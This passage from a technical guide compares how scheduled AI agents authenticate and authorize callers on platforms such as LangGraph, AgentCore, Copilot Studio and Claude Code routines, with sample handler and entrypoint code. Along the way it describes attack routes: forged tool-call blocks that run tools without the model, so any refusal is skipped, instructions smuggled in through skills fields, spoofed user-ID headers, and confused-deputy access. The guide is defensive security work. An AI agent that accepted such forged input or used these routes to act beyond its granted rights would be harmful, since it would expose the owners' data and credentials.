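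Foundry has its own timer, called routines, which is in preview. According to Microsoft, a routine calls the same endpoint that applications use, so like any schedule, it adds a caller without removing the others. The routine stores a prompt, but Microsoft's *Automate agents with routines (preview)* explains that a person who starts the routine by hand can replace its input with up to 32,768 characters of their own. Foundry records the inputs and outputs of each routine run, which would help an owner spot a replaced prompt. A direct call to the agent's endpoint would probably not appear in that history, because it bypasses the routine.

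For agents that serve several people, Foundry can be set to take the user's identity from either the Entra token or headers that the caller fills in. The header option has the same weakness as AgentCore's user header, so it is safe only if a trusted program makes every call.

### Copilot Studio

Copilot Studio is Microsoft's tool for building agents with little or no code. Its agents can run on triggers, and people can also chat with them. Microsoft offers three authentication settings, and the manual one works differently depending on the login service:

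| Setting | Who can chat | Can the owner choose which colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| No authentication | Anyone who has the link or finds the agent | No |
| Authenticate with Microsoft | People signed in through Microsoft | Yes, by sharing the agent |
| Authenticate manually, with Entra ID | People who sign in, if the owner requires it | Yes, by sharing the agent |
| Authenticate manually, with another OAuth login service | Anyone that service signs in, if the owner requires it | No |

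Classic chatbots have no authentication by default. If an owner changes this setting, the change takes effect only after they publish the agent again.

Microsoft has a control in preview that lets administrators overrule individual owners and require a login for every agent in an environment. A published agent that breaks the rule stops responding until its owner fixes it. The "No authentication" option permits anonymous agents but doesn't force any agent to be anonymous.

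An open chat matters more when the agent also has triggers. Microsoft's *Add an event trigger* warns owners, before they publish, that event triggers use the author's credentials. However, Microsoft planned a July 2026 preview of triggers that use end users' credentials, according to a notice reposted by itelio.

### LangGraph servers

A LangGraph server stores assistants (saved configurations of the agent), threads (stored conversations), runs (single executions of the agent) and crons (scheduled jobs). It offers all of them through one API.

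On LangSmith, LangChain's hosting service, callers must present a valid API key by default. A self-hosted server has "No default authentication", according to LangChain's *Authentication & access control*, so anyone who can reach it over the network can start a run unless the owner has added a check to the server or put one in front of it.

#### Why a login check is not enough

Owners can replace the default with their own authentication handler, a function that the server calls on every request. It checks the caller's credentials and either refuses the request or returns an identity. When LangChain introduced the feature, it warned that authenticated users could still reach every resource. Authentication alone identifies the caller but doesn't tie them to a particular thread or job, so any colleague with a valid login could read the scheduler's threads, start a run or create a new cron.

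Authorization handlers supply those rules. An owner can write a handler for everything on the server, for all actions on a type of resource (such as threads), or for a single action (such as starting a run). The server calls only the most specific handler that matches, so a strict general handler has no effect on requests that a more lenient, specific handler also matches.

LangChain gets this order wrong in one part of its explanation. It says the general handler in its example handles thread updates, but the example also has a handler for all thread actions, which should take precedence. An owner who trusted the explanation would expect the server to refuse updates that it allows.

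The most common pattern in LangChain's examples is to mark each thread with its creator's name and show callers only their own threads. This keeps conversations private, but it does not restrict who may prompt the agent. A colleague can still create their own thread and start a run in it with any text. The owner of a scheduled agent therefore needs a rule about who may start runs.

#### A handler for one scheduler

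The code below adapts LangChain's examples. It recognises two callers, a scheduler and a dashboard that displays finished digests. Both can log in, but only the scheduler can start a run.

```python
import os
from langgraph_sdk import Auth

auth = Auth()

CALLERS = {
    os.environ["SCHEDULER_KEY"].encode(): "scheduler",
    os.environ["DASHBOARD_KEY"].encode(): "dashboard",
}

def refuse(status):
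    raise Auth.exceptions.HTTPException(
        status_code=status, detail="Refused"
    )

@auth.authenticate
async def authenticate(headers: dict) -> Auth.types.MinimalUserDict:
    caller = CALLERS.get(headers.get(b"x-api-key"))
    if caller is None:
        refuse(401)
    return {"identity": caller}

# Everything without a more specific rule: assistants, crons, the store.
@auth.on
async def refuse_by_default(ctx: Auth.types.AuthContext, value: dict):
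    refuse(403)

# All thread actions, including starting a run.
@auth.on.threads
async def scheduler_only(ctx: Auth.types.AuthContext, value: dict):
    if ctx.user.identity != "scheduler":
        refuse(403)
    value.setdefault("metadata", {})["owner"] = "scheduler"
    return {"owner": "scheduler"}

# Either caller may read a thread that the scheduler created.
@auth.on.threads.read
async def read_digests(ctx: Auth.types.AuthContext, value: dict):
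    return {"owner": "scheduler"}
```

The owner then adds the file's path to the server's configuration file, langgraph.json, as LangChain's *Add custom authentication* describes. These handlers work on LangChain's server, whether LangSmith or the owner hosts it. They don't work if the owner uses the open-source LangGraph library inside their own web server, so the owner has to write equivalent checks there.

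Two optional LangChain features would add callers. An owner can exempt developers who use Studio, LangChain's debugging tool, from authorization rules. An owner can also set a hosted server to accept LangSmith API keys alongside the owner's authentication. An owner with one scheduler has little reason to use either.

#### The server's own scheduled jobs

The code relies on a timer outside the server to send the scheduler's key. LangGraph also has a built-in timer, which the owner sets up with a schedule, an assistant and an input. According to LangChain's *Use cron jobs*, the server sends that same input to a new thread each time.

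The request format in LangChain's *Create Cron* includes the input, so anyone allowed to create a cron also chooses the prompt that the server runs on schedule. A colleague whom the owner has barred from starting runs could create a cron to get around that rule. The general handler above prevents this by refusing all cron requests. An owner who wants the built-in timer would add a handler that lets one trusted identity create crons.

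LangChain's guide to access control doesn't say whether runs started by the built-in timer pass through the authorization handlers. The owner should test this by creating a cron, adding the handlers and checking whether the next run still starts.

### When the permission check itself fails

All of these checks depend on a service that can break. If the server can't find out whether a caller has permission, it has to either refuse the request or let it through.

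CNOE is an open-source project that builds tools for companies' internal developer platforms. Its *Contract* requires a caller to have "can_use" permission for the particular agent before starting it, sending it a single request or resuming an interrupted run. If the authorization service denies permission or doesn't respond, the request must end before any agent runs. The caller then gets an error message with instructions to contact an administrator after a denial, or to try again if the service didn't respond.

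CNOE requires the check twice, once where requests enter the platform and again in the service that runs the agent. The second check should catch a caller who reaches that service directly, as the reporting script could to get around a gateway on AWS. Checking again before a run resumes also stops anyone who lost permission during the interruption from continuing.

Cancelling a run requires only a login, because it stops work instead of starting it. An owner can therefore stop a runaway agent even during an authorization outage. But a signed-in colleague who knew the IDs of the agent and the conversation might be able to cancel a legitimate run.

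Refusing prompts while the authorization service is down means the news agent could miss its 06:00 digest unless the timer tries again. That is a small loss compared with running a stranger's prompt, but an owner whose agent does urgent work would need a more reliable authorization service.

A LangGraph owner can let callers in by accident, because LangChain treats an authorization handler that returns nothing as having granted full access. If a handler asks an outside service for permission, the service times out, and the handler only logs the error, the server would let the caller in. The owner can prevent this by having the handler raise a refusal in every branch that doesn't explicitly grant access.

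### A separate permission for what the agent starts

ServiceNow, whose software automates office work, lets customers build automated procedures called flows, which an agent can start. In *Understanding invoke_from_ai ACL in ServiceNow*, Estéfano describes a permission that controls whether a user may start a particular flow through AI. ServiceNow adds this check later, immediately before the agent runs the flow, so a person might be allowed to chat with the agent but not to have it start a payment.

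ServiceNow checks the user behind the request, not the agent. When no user is present, as on a scheduled run, it checks a system user instead, and that account's roles determine what the agent may start. By default, two built-in rules cover all flows in ServiceNow's global scope, but flows in a customer's own application need their own rule before an agent can start them. Flows that start from their own triggers do not go through this check.

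### Defaults and narrowest grants compared

| Platform | Default | Who can invoke | How the timer authenticates | Narrowest grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Run | Private | Project Owners and Editors, Cloud Run Admins and Invokers | OIDC token for a service account | Invoker role on one service |
| Google Agent Runtime | Permission required | Anyone with the query permission | OAuth token for a service account | Custom role with only the query permission, on one agent |
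| Microsoft Foundry, current agents | Entra login and a project role required | Foundry Users, Project Managers and Foundry Owners | Foundry calls the endpoint for a routine; an outside timer needs an Entra identity | Custom invoke-only role on a project with one agent |
| Microsoft Foundry, older Agent Applications | Entra login and a role required | Anyone with the invoke permission on the application | Entra identity | Custom invoke-only role on one application |
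| Copilot Studio | Set for each agent; classic chatbots start open | Anyone with the link, or only people who sign in | Author's credentials, with end users' credentials planned for preview | Microsoft or Entra login, shared with named people |
| LangGraph on LangSmith | API key required | Anyone with a valid key | API key, or the owner's own scheme | Handler that lets only the scheduler start runs |
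| LangGraph, self-hosted | No authentication | Anyone who can reach the server | No credentials needed until the owner adds a check | Handler that lets only the scheduler start runs |

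## Fixing the task so callers cannot supply a prompt

On most of these platforms, even the narrowest permission lets its holder write the agent's task. For example, a timer with the Invoker role on one Cloud Run service can send that service any text, and so can anyone who steals the timer's credentials.

Many scheduled agents don't need that text. The news agent does two jobs on a schedule. The current time determines which one is due, so the agent needs only a start signal from outside. This supports the second view, which is that a job doing the same work every time should have no text field for callers to fill.

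Fixing the task limits the harm when the permission check lets in the wrong caller. The reporting script, which is allowed to invoke every agent in the account, could make a fixed-task news agent collect headlines at an odd hour. It could not ask for the digests, edit a snapshot or request the execution role's credentials, because it could not send the agent its own instructions. Checking the request is also simple enough to get right. A few lines of code compare it with a short list before the model runs, so nobody has to judge whether text looks hostile.

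A caller can still start extra runs of a fixed task. For the news agent, that means a larger bill and perhaps a second digest, but an invoice agent could pay the same supplier twice, which would be much more serious. The owner should cap the number of runs per hour and make each job safe to repeat, for example by recording which invoices the agent has already paid. A fixed task also doesn't protect the agent from instructions hidden in the web pages it reads.

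### Three places to keep the prompt

An owner can store the prompt in the schedule itself. AWS's *Using universal targets in EventBridge Scheduler* describes schedules that call an AWS API directly, with no trigger function in between. The owner supplies a role allowed to make the call, the address of the API action, and an "Input", a JSON document of request parameters. For an agent, that document would contain the prompt, so every run would send the same words. AWS rules out some actions, including any that begin with "invokeModel", but its list doesn't exclude InvokeHarness or InvokeAgentRuntime. The worked examples call Lambda, SQS and the workflow service Step Functions, so an owner should test a direct call to an agent before relying on one. A schedule also has no code that could post the agent's digest to Telegram.

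Redpanda's *Run an Agent on a Schedule* describes a finished product built this way. Redpanda, a data-streaming company that also hosts agents, lets an owner attach up to ten schedules to an agent, each with its own fixed prompt. The agent receives the prompt as an ordinary user message. Redpanda records a transcript but doesn't deliver the reply, so an agent that writes a digest has to send it with one of its own tools.

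Hanchett keeps the prompts in the trigger function instead. Unlike stored text, code can, for example, choose a prompt by the hour or fetch a secret. cronix, a tool for managing scheduled jobs, uses a function for a similar reason. Its *AWS EventBridge Scheduler backend* explains that EventBridge Scheduler fixes a request's body and headers when someone creates the schedule, but cronix needs a fresh timestamp and signature for every run. cronix schedules therefore send only an application name, a job name and an index number. The recommended target is a small Lambda function that looks up the job, signs the request and sends it.

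Both designs fix what the timer sends, but callers can still send any text directly to the agent's API. To prevent this, the owner has to fix the task in the agent's entrypoint, which can either ignore the request body or accept only names from a list.

| Where the prompt is | What reaches the agent on a scheduled run | What a direct caller can send | Who can change the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
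| Schedule | The whole prompt | Any prompt | Anyone who can edit the schedule |
| Trigger function | The whole prompt | Any prompt | Anyone who can change the function's code |
| Agent's entrypoint | A start signal or a task name | A start signal or a listed task name | Anyone who can deploy the agent's code |

The entrypoint design suits agents that run the owner's own code, as on AgentCore Runtime. It is harder to apply on the managed harness that the news agent uses, because AWS requires a messages field in every InvokeHarness call and leaves the customer to decide which messages are acceptable. Hanchett could rebuild the agent with a custom entrypoint, or treat the trigger function as the entrypoint and use invoke permissions to stop anyone else from calling the harness.

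### An entrypoint that accepts only task names

The pseudocode below gives the news agent two named tasks. The model and tools are constants in the owner's code.

```python
TASKS = {
    "collect": "Hourly run. Collect stories and save them.",
    "summarise": "Generate summary. Cover the last six hours.",
}

def entrypoint(request):
    # The body must be an object with one field, "task".
    if not isinstance(request, dict) or set(request) != {"task"}:
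        return refuse("Unexpected fields")

    name = request["task"]
    if not isinstance(name, str) or name not in TASKS:
        return refuse("Unknown task")

    return run_agent(prompt=TASKS[name], model=MODEL, tools=TOOLS)
```

Three requests show how it works:

- **Valid task name:** `{"task": "collect"}` passes both checks. The agent receives the stored sentence about collecting stories, and none of the caller's own words.
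- **Free text:** `{"prompt": "Print every saved digest"}` fails the first check because the field has the wrong name. Moving the same sentence into the task field fails the second check, because the sentence isn't on the list.
- **Extra fields:** `{"task": "collect", "model": "expensive-model"}` fails the first check, even though the task name is valid.

Refusing the request is better than ignoring the extra field and running the task, although ignoring it would also be safe here because the function never reads a model from the request. The owner can see from a refusal in the log that a caller is misconfigured or probing, and the rule keeps working if a later developer starts passing the whole request to the agent.

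Some jobs need a little information from the caller. For example, an operator who wants to rebuild last Tuesday's digest has to supply the date. The owner can add a date field, parse its contents as a date, and write the result into the prompt in a standard format, which leaves no room for an instruction. A free-text field such as "notes" would let callers put instructions in the prompt again.

The entrypoint can't check requests that bypass it, such as those that use AgentCore's two command actions. Fixing the task therefore gives little protection if many callers still have permission to use those actions.

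### What a request can carry besides text

Agent frameworks accept structured messages as well as plain strings. A message consists of blocks, and some types normally come from the model or a tool. A tool-call block names a tool and its arguments. The model usually generates this block, and the framework then runs the tool.

A caller may be able to write that block instead. Strands Agents, an open-source framework for building agents, warns that its Python version trusts any input that isn't a string. If the last message contains a tool-call block, the agent immediately runs the named tool with the arguments in the block, without calling the model first. This bypasses any refusal the model might have given to a written request to print its credentials.

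The managed harness rejects tool-call blocks in the final message, whichever tool they name. AWS does not provide this protection for agents that run the owner's own code, so their entrypoint must check that the prompt is a string and reject or remove any tool-call blocks before passing the input on.

Removing tool calls from a caller's messages can take more than one pass. The Python framework looks for a tool call only in the last message, so deleting a message that contains nothing else can leave another tool call in the new last message. Strands Agents publishes a function that keeps removing tool calls until the last message has none. Earlier messages can still contain forged tool results, which mislead the model about what a tool returned. An entrypoint that accepts only a string, or only a task name, avoids both problems.

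The harness does accept tool results, because some tools run in the caller's own program. The model requests the tool, the harness stores that request in the session, and the caller sends back the result. According to AWS, a result without a matching stored request cannot resume one of these tools.

The harness restricts its other fields much less. A caller can replace the system prompt, the tools and the limits, and can also set parameters that the harness passes unchanged to the model provider. In a configuration for OpenAI's models, these parameters can replace the outgoing request's headers, including the one that contains its credentials. In a configuration for LiteLLM, a library that connects to many model providers, they can make the agent's machine try to assume a different IAM role. AWS says this succeeds only if the execution role has permission to assume the other role, and suggests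 denying that permission where the agent doesn't need it.

Callers can also supply instructions through the skills field. A skill is a bundle of instructions and scripts that the harness fetches from file storage or a Git repository when a call begins. A caller can name their own source, and the harness treats whatever it finds there as trusted. Checking the message text for hostile wording would miss these instructions because they aren't in the message.

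| Part of the request | Managed harness | Agent with the owner's own entrypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-call block in the final message | Harness rejects it | Developer must reject it |
| Tool-result block | Harness accepts it | Developer must reject it, unless callers run tools for the agent |
| Model, provider address and provider parameters | Harness accepts them; developer must remove or restrict them before the call | No effect unless the developer's code uses them |
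| Skills | Harness accepts them; developer must remove or restrict them before the call | No effect unless the developer's code uses them |
| System prompt, tools and limits | Harness accepts them; developer must remove or restrict them before the call | No effect unless the developer's code uses them |

AWS tells developers to do this filtering in their own application before it calls InvokeHarness. That works for people who can reach the agent only through the application. A caller with its own InvokeHarness permission can fill in every field directly, so keeping the task fixed on the managed harness depends on who has that permission.

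An agent can still change even when its prompt is fixed. In November 2026, AWS gave the managed harness new default instructions and built-in tools, including tools for fetching web pages and delegating work to other agents. It warned that the defaults can change again, and told owners who need fixed behaviour to set the model and instructions explicitly and list each permitted tool. Hanchett set the model and instructions but didn't list the permitted tools. The same hourly prompt could therefore go to an agent with more tools than the one Hanchett tested.

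### Claude Code routines

A routine in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a saved prompt together with the code repositories and connected services that the agent may use. Anthropic now calls routines "scheduled tasks", but the API still uses the old name. A routine can start on a schedule, through an API call, or after a GitHub event. An API caller can't replace the saved prompt but can send text to go with it, so a routine is somewhere between a fixed task and an open prompt.

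Each routine has its own endpoint and token. According to Anthropic's *Trigger a routine through the API*, the token can only start that routine. It cannot be used to read anything or to access other routines or account data. Generating a new token revokes the old one. The API returns the new session's ID and a link to it, but none of the agent's output. Someone who stole a routine's token would therefore not receive the agent's reply directly, unlike the intruder in the earlier trace, who received the news agent's reply.

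Anthropic also limits callers to 30 runs an hour per routine and 100 API calls an hour per account. Every successful call creates a new session, so a program that retries a call may run the job twice.

The request body has one recognised field, an optional text field that holds up to 65,536 characters. Anthropic ignores any other field and does not parse the text, so the agent receives any JSON in it as a literal string. This should rule out the tool-call blocks and the model and skill settings that cause problems on AWS. A caller can still send a very long instruction.

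Anthropic deals with that by putting the text in a block marked as untrusted data, with an instruction that Claude not follow directions in it unless the saved prompt says to. Anthropic's stated reason is that anyone holding the token can send text, so a leaked token should not let a stranger give the routine direct orders. Anthropic's *Automate work with routines*, an earlier version of the same documentation, described the field without mentioning a label, so the protection may be newer than the field.

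The text has no effect unless the saved prompt mentions it, and the prompt's wording determines how much control the caller gets. Telling Claude to investigate the alert in the block gives the caller some control over what the agent investigates, while telling it to follow any instructions in the block gives the caller control of the whole task. Even with careful wording, the label works only if the model follows it. For a job that doesn't need the text, the entrypoint in the pseudocode provides a stronger guarantee because it rejects free text before any model reads it.

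A monitoring tool that reports errors has to send text to the agent, since the agent can't investigate an alert it hasn't received. The news agent needs no text from a caller, so as a routine it could run on a schedule alone, with no API token for anyone to steal.

### Who controls a fixed prompt

Fixing the task prevents callers from writing the prompt, but anyone who can edit the schedule, the trigger function or the agent can still do so.

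Permission to edit a schedule matters most when the schedule contains the prompt. The AWS permissions that cronix lists for its operators include UpdateSchedule and PassRole, the right to hand a role to an AWS service. Its sample policy grants them on every resource. An operator with that policy could rewrite a prompt stored in any schedule in the account, and the timer would deliver the new text with its usual credentials. Editing the news agent's schedule would do less harm, because the trigger function ignores what the schedule sends.

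When the prompt is stored in a trigger function, anyone who can deploy new code to that function can change the prompt. Others may be able to change it too if the function reads its instructions from somewhere else. For example, cronix's recommended function can load job details from a storage bucket or a parameter store, so anyone with write access to either could redirect a job.

The agent's own instructions are easy to overlook. Hanchett's hourly sentence works because the system prompt defines what the agent should do when it receives the words "hourly run". Someone who rewrote that part could give the agent a different job without changing the schedule or the function. AWS requires three permissions to update a harness: UpdateHarness, UpdateAgentRuntime and UpdateMemory. The deny policies given earlier for the news agent cover only actions that begin with "Invoke", so a developer with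 broad access could still rewrite the system prompt.

Redpanda lets only the person who created a schedule change its prompt, timing or time zone, or resume it after a pause, because each run acts on the creator's behalf. Colleagues with permission to edit the schedule can rename or pause it. But anyone with permission to edit the agent can change its system prompt, its model or the servers that supply its tools, and Redpanda acknowledges that this changes what every scheduled run does.

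Claude Code routines have a similar gap. A routine belongs to one person's account, but most runs also load skills from the repositories that the routine copies at the start, so a colleague who can commit to one of those repositories can add instructions. A routine that starts when someone opens a pull request (a proposed code change) may be more exposed. If the pull request is in the routine's first repository, the run starts from the proposed version, so a skill in it might load before anybody has reviewed it. The owner can reduce this risk with a filter that limits the routine to pull requests by named authors.

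Edits to an agent are easier to supervise than calls to it. Few people need to edit a finished agent, an organisation can require a second person to approve each change, and AWS records configuration changes in CloudTrail. But a hostile edit affects every later run that the real timer starts, while a hostile prompt sent through the API affects only one run unless it leaves changes that affect later runs. Owners should put the prompt, the trigger function's code and the agent's instructions through the same review process, and give update permissions to the deployment system instead of to individual developers.

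### Prompts for testing and questions

Developers will object that they need to try different prompts. AWS's *Models and instructions* presents the harness's per-call settings as a way to do this, since a developer can compare many combinations of model, prompt and tools in the time one redeployment would take. Hanchett also tested the news agent by prompting it after deployment. A developer who had to redeploy the agent to change one sentence would soon want to restore the text field.

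Developers can try out new prompts in a separate test deployment. It can run the same agent behind an entrypoint that accepts free text, with its own storage and an execution role that can't reach production data. Only the developers should have permission to invoke it. Once they settle on a prompt, they can add it to the production agent's list through the normal review. The production code should contain no way to accept free text. If both deployments shared an "allow prompts" setting, someone could switch it on in production during an urgent repair and forget to switch it off.

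Some faults will appear only with production data. If a damaged snapshot spoils the digest, the developer can copy that file to the test deployment and reproduce the problem. An operator with the command permission can also inspect the files in place, as Hanchett does, without using any tokens.

A list of task names cannot anticipate every question, and Hanchett wants to be able to ask the news agent at any time what is trending in AI. A second agent could answer such questions from the finished digests. Since November 2026, AWS has let agents on AgentCore Runtime use a customer's own storage bucket as a folder. The scheduled agent could save its digests there, and the second agent could have read-only access to them. An unwanted prompt to the second agent could then reveal some public headlines but could not change the files that the next digest depends on.

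## Running with the rights of the person behind the request

Sending questions to a second, read-only agent works for the news agent because its digests contain only public headlines. An invoice agent is harder to split this way, because a finance director and a branch manager may both want to ask about last month's bills, but the director is allowed to see every payment and the manager only those of one branch. On the third view, the agent should do for each of them only what that person could do without it.

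If a platform limits each run to the rights of whoever requested it, an extra caller gains almost nothing. Suppose the reporting script asks the invoice agent for suppliers' bank details. The run has only the script's rights, so the finance database rejects the query, as it would if the script had sent it directly. This works however the prompt is worded, and even if nobody has noticed that the script's permission to invoke the agent is too broad. Callers can still write their own questions, which a fixed task would prevent. The rule also limits prompt injection, because an instruction hidden in an invoice can't make the agent access data that the person who started the run couldn't access. The instruction could still make the agent misuse data that person can access, and the script could still run up the model bill.

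When a person invokes an agent, Redpanda gives the run only the permissions that the agent and the person share. If the agent can read invoices and contracts, and the person can read invoices and payroll, the run can read only invoices.

### The confused-deputy condition

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, define the problem exactly. They represent permissions as a set of pairs, R. The pair (a, b) is in R if a may access or influence b, where a and b can be people, programs, files or databases. The agent has its own pairs. When a logged-in user asks for something and the agent accesses a target to provide it, the agent is a confused deputy if:

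`(user, target) ∉ R  and  (agent, target) ∈ R`

The user isn't allowed to access the target, but the agent is, and it does so for the user. In one example, an employee with no access to the HR database asks an agent for everyone's salaries, and the agent looks them up with its own administrative rights.

The reporting script is in the same position when it calls the invoice agent:

| Pair | In R? | Who checks it |
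|---|---|---|
| (script, agent) | Yes | AWS, when the call arrives |
| (agent, database) | Yes | The database, when the agent sends a query |
| (script, database) | No | Nobody |

Both checks pass, and the script gets the data. Running with the requester's rights means checking the third pair as well, before each access.

The condition would be false for every caller if owners followed AWS's advice to keep the execution role no more privileged than its callers. The news agent's execution role already goes against that advice because it must be able to open a browser. The agent's most regular caller is the trigger function, whose role can call the agent and fetch a bot token but has no need to open a browser.

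Siu and colleagues class the confused deputy as a failure of "source authorization", which requires instructions to come from authenticated sources. The salary request would satisfy their formula for this requirement, because the employee has logged in. It would probably violate their formula for data isolation, which requires permission for each flow of information from a source to a destination, because the employee's request flows into a database query.

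A check on the requester can also miss an earlier caller's influence. In the trace of the news agent, an intruder altered a snapshot that the timer's next run read. That run's requester is legitimate, so the check would pass. To catch the intruder, a platform would have to track which input led to each action and where that input came from. Siu and colleagues include functions that supply this information, but only as ideal specifications that real systems can approximate, and they did not build or test them.

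### Whose rights a schedule uses

When the news agent runs at 06:00, its owner may be asleep. Siu and colleagues count a logged-out user as an unauthenticated source, like a web page, so the only authenticated requester is the timer. With only the timer's rights, the agent could do almost nothing. The platform therefore has to let the run use somebody else's rights or give the agent rights of its own.

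Redpanda and Claude Code run a schedule as the person who created it. Inkeep makes software for building agents, and its preview page *Scheduled Triggers* describes schedules that run as a named user. The platform rechecks that user's access before each run. AWS runs an agent under the agent's execution role, which doesn't belong to any particular person.

| Identity | Creator leaves | Creator or named user loses access | Someone else starts a run |
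|---|---|---|---|
| Creator, on Redpanda | Instructions for schedules don't say | Later runs should lose the same access | A colleague who invokes the agent directly uses their own rights |
| Creator, on Claude Code | Instructions for removing a member don't mention routines | Without a GitHub connection, runs stop, and the routine turns off after 72 hours | A holder of the routine's API token starts it as the creator |
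| Named user, on Inkeep | No effect, unless the creator is the named user | Run fails if the named user can no longer use the project | Only administrators and owners may; the run acts as the named user |
| Execution role, on AWS | Schedule continues | Schedule continues | Run has the role's rights, whoever starts it |

#### The creator

Redpanda attributes each scheduled run to the schedule's creator in transcripts and cost reports, even after someone else edits the schedule. But the run doesn't include the creator's group memberships from the company's login service. For example, if the creator can use a tool only as a member of the support group, the scheduled run can't use it until somebody grants the creator access by name.

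Those individual grants need review when the creator changes jobs. If a company withdraws access by removing people from groups, the grants would remain and the schedule could keep using them. Policies that deny access to a group may also fail. Redpanda's *Manage Access Policies* suggests denying a group access to agents tagged as production, but a scheduled run that carries no groups might not match that policy. An owner who relies on such a policy should test it.

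If a creator loses access, the digest may stop arriving. Redpanda records failed runs in the schedule's history but doesn't notify anyone about them.

According to Anthropic, a Claude Code routine's commits carry the creator's GitHub name, and its Slack messages come from the creator's linked account. The saved prompt sets the run's task, but Anthropic does not treat it as live input from the creator, so it can't serve as approval for an action during the run. A second model usually allows or blocks actions that would otherwise wait for approval, but some actions still pause the run until the creator answers.

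Anthropic's *What happens to a user's data when they are removed* covers projects, chats and skills, but not routines, so companies may be unsure what happens to a routine after its creator leaves. An administrator should ask the person to delete their routines before leaving, and should revoke the GitHub and Slack access the routines use.

Gumloop's *What Happens to Existing Triggers When I Change an Agent Collaborator's Role?* states that Gumloop, another agent platform, deletes a trigger as soon as its creator loses read access to the agent, with no grace period. This prevents abandoned schedules, but removing one employee could also end a job that a whole team relies on. If a creator loses edit access but can still view the agent, their trigger keeps running and they cannot pause or delete it, so an editor or owner has to stop it for them.

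#### A named user

By default, Inkeep runs a schedule without any user's identity and skips tools that need a person's credentials. Anyone who can edit the project can create a schedule that runs as themselves, but only the organisation's administrators and owners can set one to run as someone else.

The same restriction applies to the "Run Now" button and to repeating an old run. Without it, a junior colleague could press the button on a schedule that runs as the finance director and start a job with the director's credentials. Inkeep states no similar rule about who may edit the message in such a schedule. An owner should find out who can, because a colleague who rewrote the message could have their own instructions carried out with the director's credentials at the next run.

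Before each run, Inkeep checks the named user's access to the project. That user could keep this access but lose permission to see certain records in Jira, a work-tracking tool. The run would still pass Inkeep's check, so Jira itself would have to refuse the request.

#### The agent's own identity

The execution role suits a job that should outlast any one employee. The invoices still need reconciling after the person who set up the schedule resigns, and the owner can list exactly what the role may do. But the resignation doesn't prompt anyone to ask whether the job should continue, so the company needs to record who is responsible for the agent.

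Using the role also does not solve the confused-deputy problem for callers with fewer rights than the agent. A colleague who starts an extra run gets the role's access, so owners who choose this identity rely on a short list of callers, a fixed task or a narrow role to limit the risk.

### How a person's identity travels on AgentCore

A person can use an AgentCore agent with their own rights if they call it with a JWT. The process has five steps:

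1. The person logs in, receives a token from the company's login service, and sends it with the prompt.
2. AgentCore validates the token.
3. AgentCore issues a workload access token, which represents both the agent and the person.
4. The agent uses that token to get the person's own credentials for an outside service. In AWS's sample, the service is Google Drive.
5. Google Drive receives the person's credentials and applies that person's permissions.

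The last step adds the missing check. Google already keeps a record of who may read each file, so the agent's developer doesn't have to copy those rules.

An AWS example takes a similar approach to controlling access to AWS resources. When an employee logs in, a small program adds their department to the token. AWS can then read the department as a tag when it issues temporary credentials, and an access policy can depend on that tag.

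The execution role's credentials are still available inside the agent's machine, alongside these personal ones. If that role has broad access to the finance database, a caller could use it to bypass the check on their own rights.

#### Why the timer has no user to pass on

AWS warns that a harness does not pass a user's identity to its tools when the caller signs its requests, as the news agent's trigger function does. The agent therefore can't look up a person's stored tokens or exchange one token for another on that person's behalf.

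Switching the timer to JWTs would not be enough, because a token that a login service can issue to the timer identifies a program rather than a person. The owner could save their own token in the trigger function, but it would soon expire.

AWS recommends using separate credentials for when an agent acts for a person and when it works alone. In the first case, the person logs in and grants access. In the second, the agent logs in as itself, and AWS's *get_workload_access_token* describes a separate call for this. Because each deployed version accepts only one type of login, an owner who wanted both would deploy two versions. The scheduled version would use its own narrow role, and the version that answers questions would require a JWT from each person.

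#### The user-ID header

The general invocation API has a header in which the caller names a user. The trigger function could apparently put the owner's name there, and the agent could then fetch the owner's stored tokens at 06:00 without anyone logging in. AWS intends the header for companies that manage their own user identifiers and for developers who don't yet have a login service.

However, AgentCore doesn't verify the name, so the reporting script could name the finance director if it had permission to use the header. If a service then checked whether the director may read the payments, the check would pass even though the director hadn't made the request. An intruder who took over the trigger function could do the same, unless a further condition limited the names the function could use.

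AWS tells owners to grant this permission only to trusted callers and only on specific agents. It also recommends logging each caller and the name it supplied, so an investigator could see that the script had named the director. Where callers always have a JWT, AWS advises denying both the header and the call the agent uses to turn an unverified name into a token.

### Lending the creator's access to other people

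One objection to running an agent as its creator is that anyone who can start or change the run can use the creator's access. Suppose a finance director creates a weekly routine that summarises payments. A colleague who isn't allowed to see those payments obtains the routine's API token or edits instructions that the routine loads. The colleague's request then runs with the director's access, which again meets the confused-deputy condition. An execution role that could read only that week's payments would have exposed less.

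Claude Code's defaults strengthen this objection. Anthropic includes all of the creator's connected services in a new routine by default, and the agent can write to them as well as read them. GitHub applies its branch rules to the access that the creator connected. If that access can bypass a rule, the rule won't stop a routine running on Anthropic's own machines from pushing code. A senior developer's routine may therefore be able to change branches that a junior developer's could not.

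The creator can delegate only part of their access. The director can remove every connected service except the payment system, select only the repositories the job needs and restrict network access. Anthropic also limits the API token to that one routine. In Redpanda, the agent's own permissions set a second limit on the run, which doesn't rely on the creator.

This reply is sound, but it depends on who narrows the agent's access. On Claude Code, a busy creator has to remove unneeded services one by one, and the routine works just as well if they don't. Redpanda's second limit is more dependable because someone has to grant the agent each permission, although granting too many would undo the benefit.

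A run with carefully narrowed rights is much like an agent with its own small role. The main differences are that its actions are attributed to a person and that it should lose access when that person does. Both help with a personal job, such as drafting the creator's own status report, but they are a nuisance for a payroll job, which has to continue when the creator leaves.

### Research on delegated authority

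Recent papers propose ways to pass on part of a person's authority and prove that nobody has enlarged it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and argues that each consequential action should be traceable to a human, stay within what that human delegated, and be open to challenge afterwards. It proposes checking authority at every tool call, since a credential issued at the start is weak evidence that the person authorised a particular action.

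Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, built such a check. Their broker is a program between agents and tools that works as follows:

1. A person's grant becomes a signed token that lists the permitted actions.
2. When one agent passes part of the job to another, the broker issues a new token. It expires soon, works only for the receiving agent, and can remove permissions but never add them.
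3. The broker checks the token before every tool call, without consulting the model.
4. Revoking a token also revokes all tokens derived from it.

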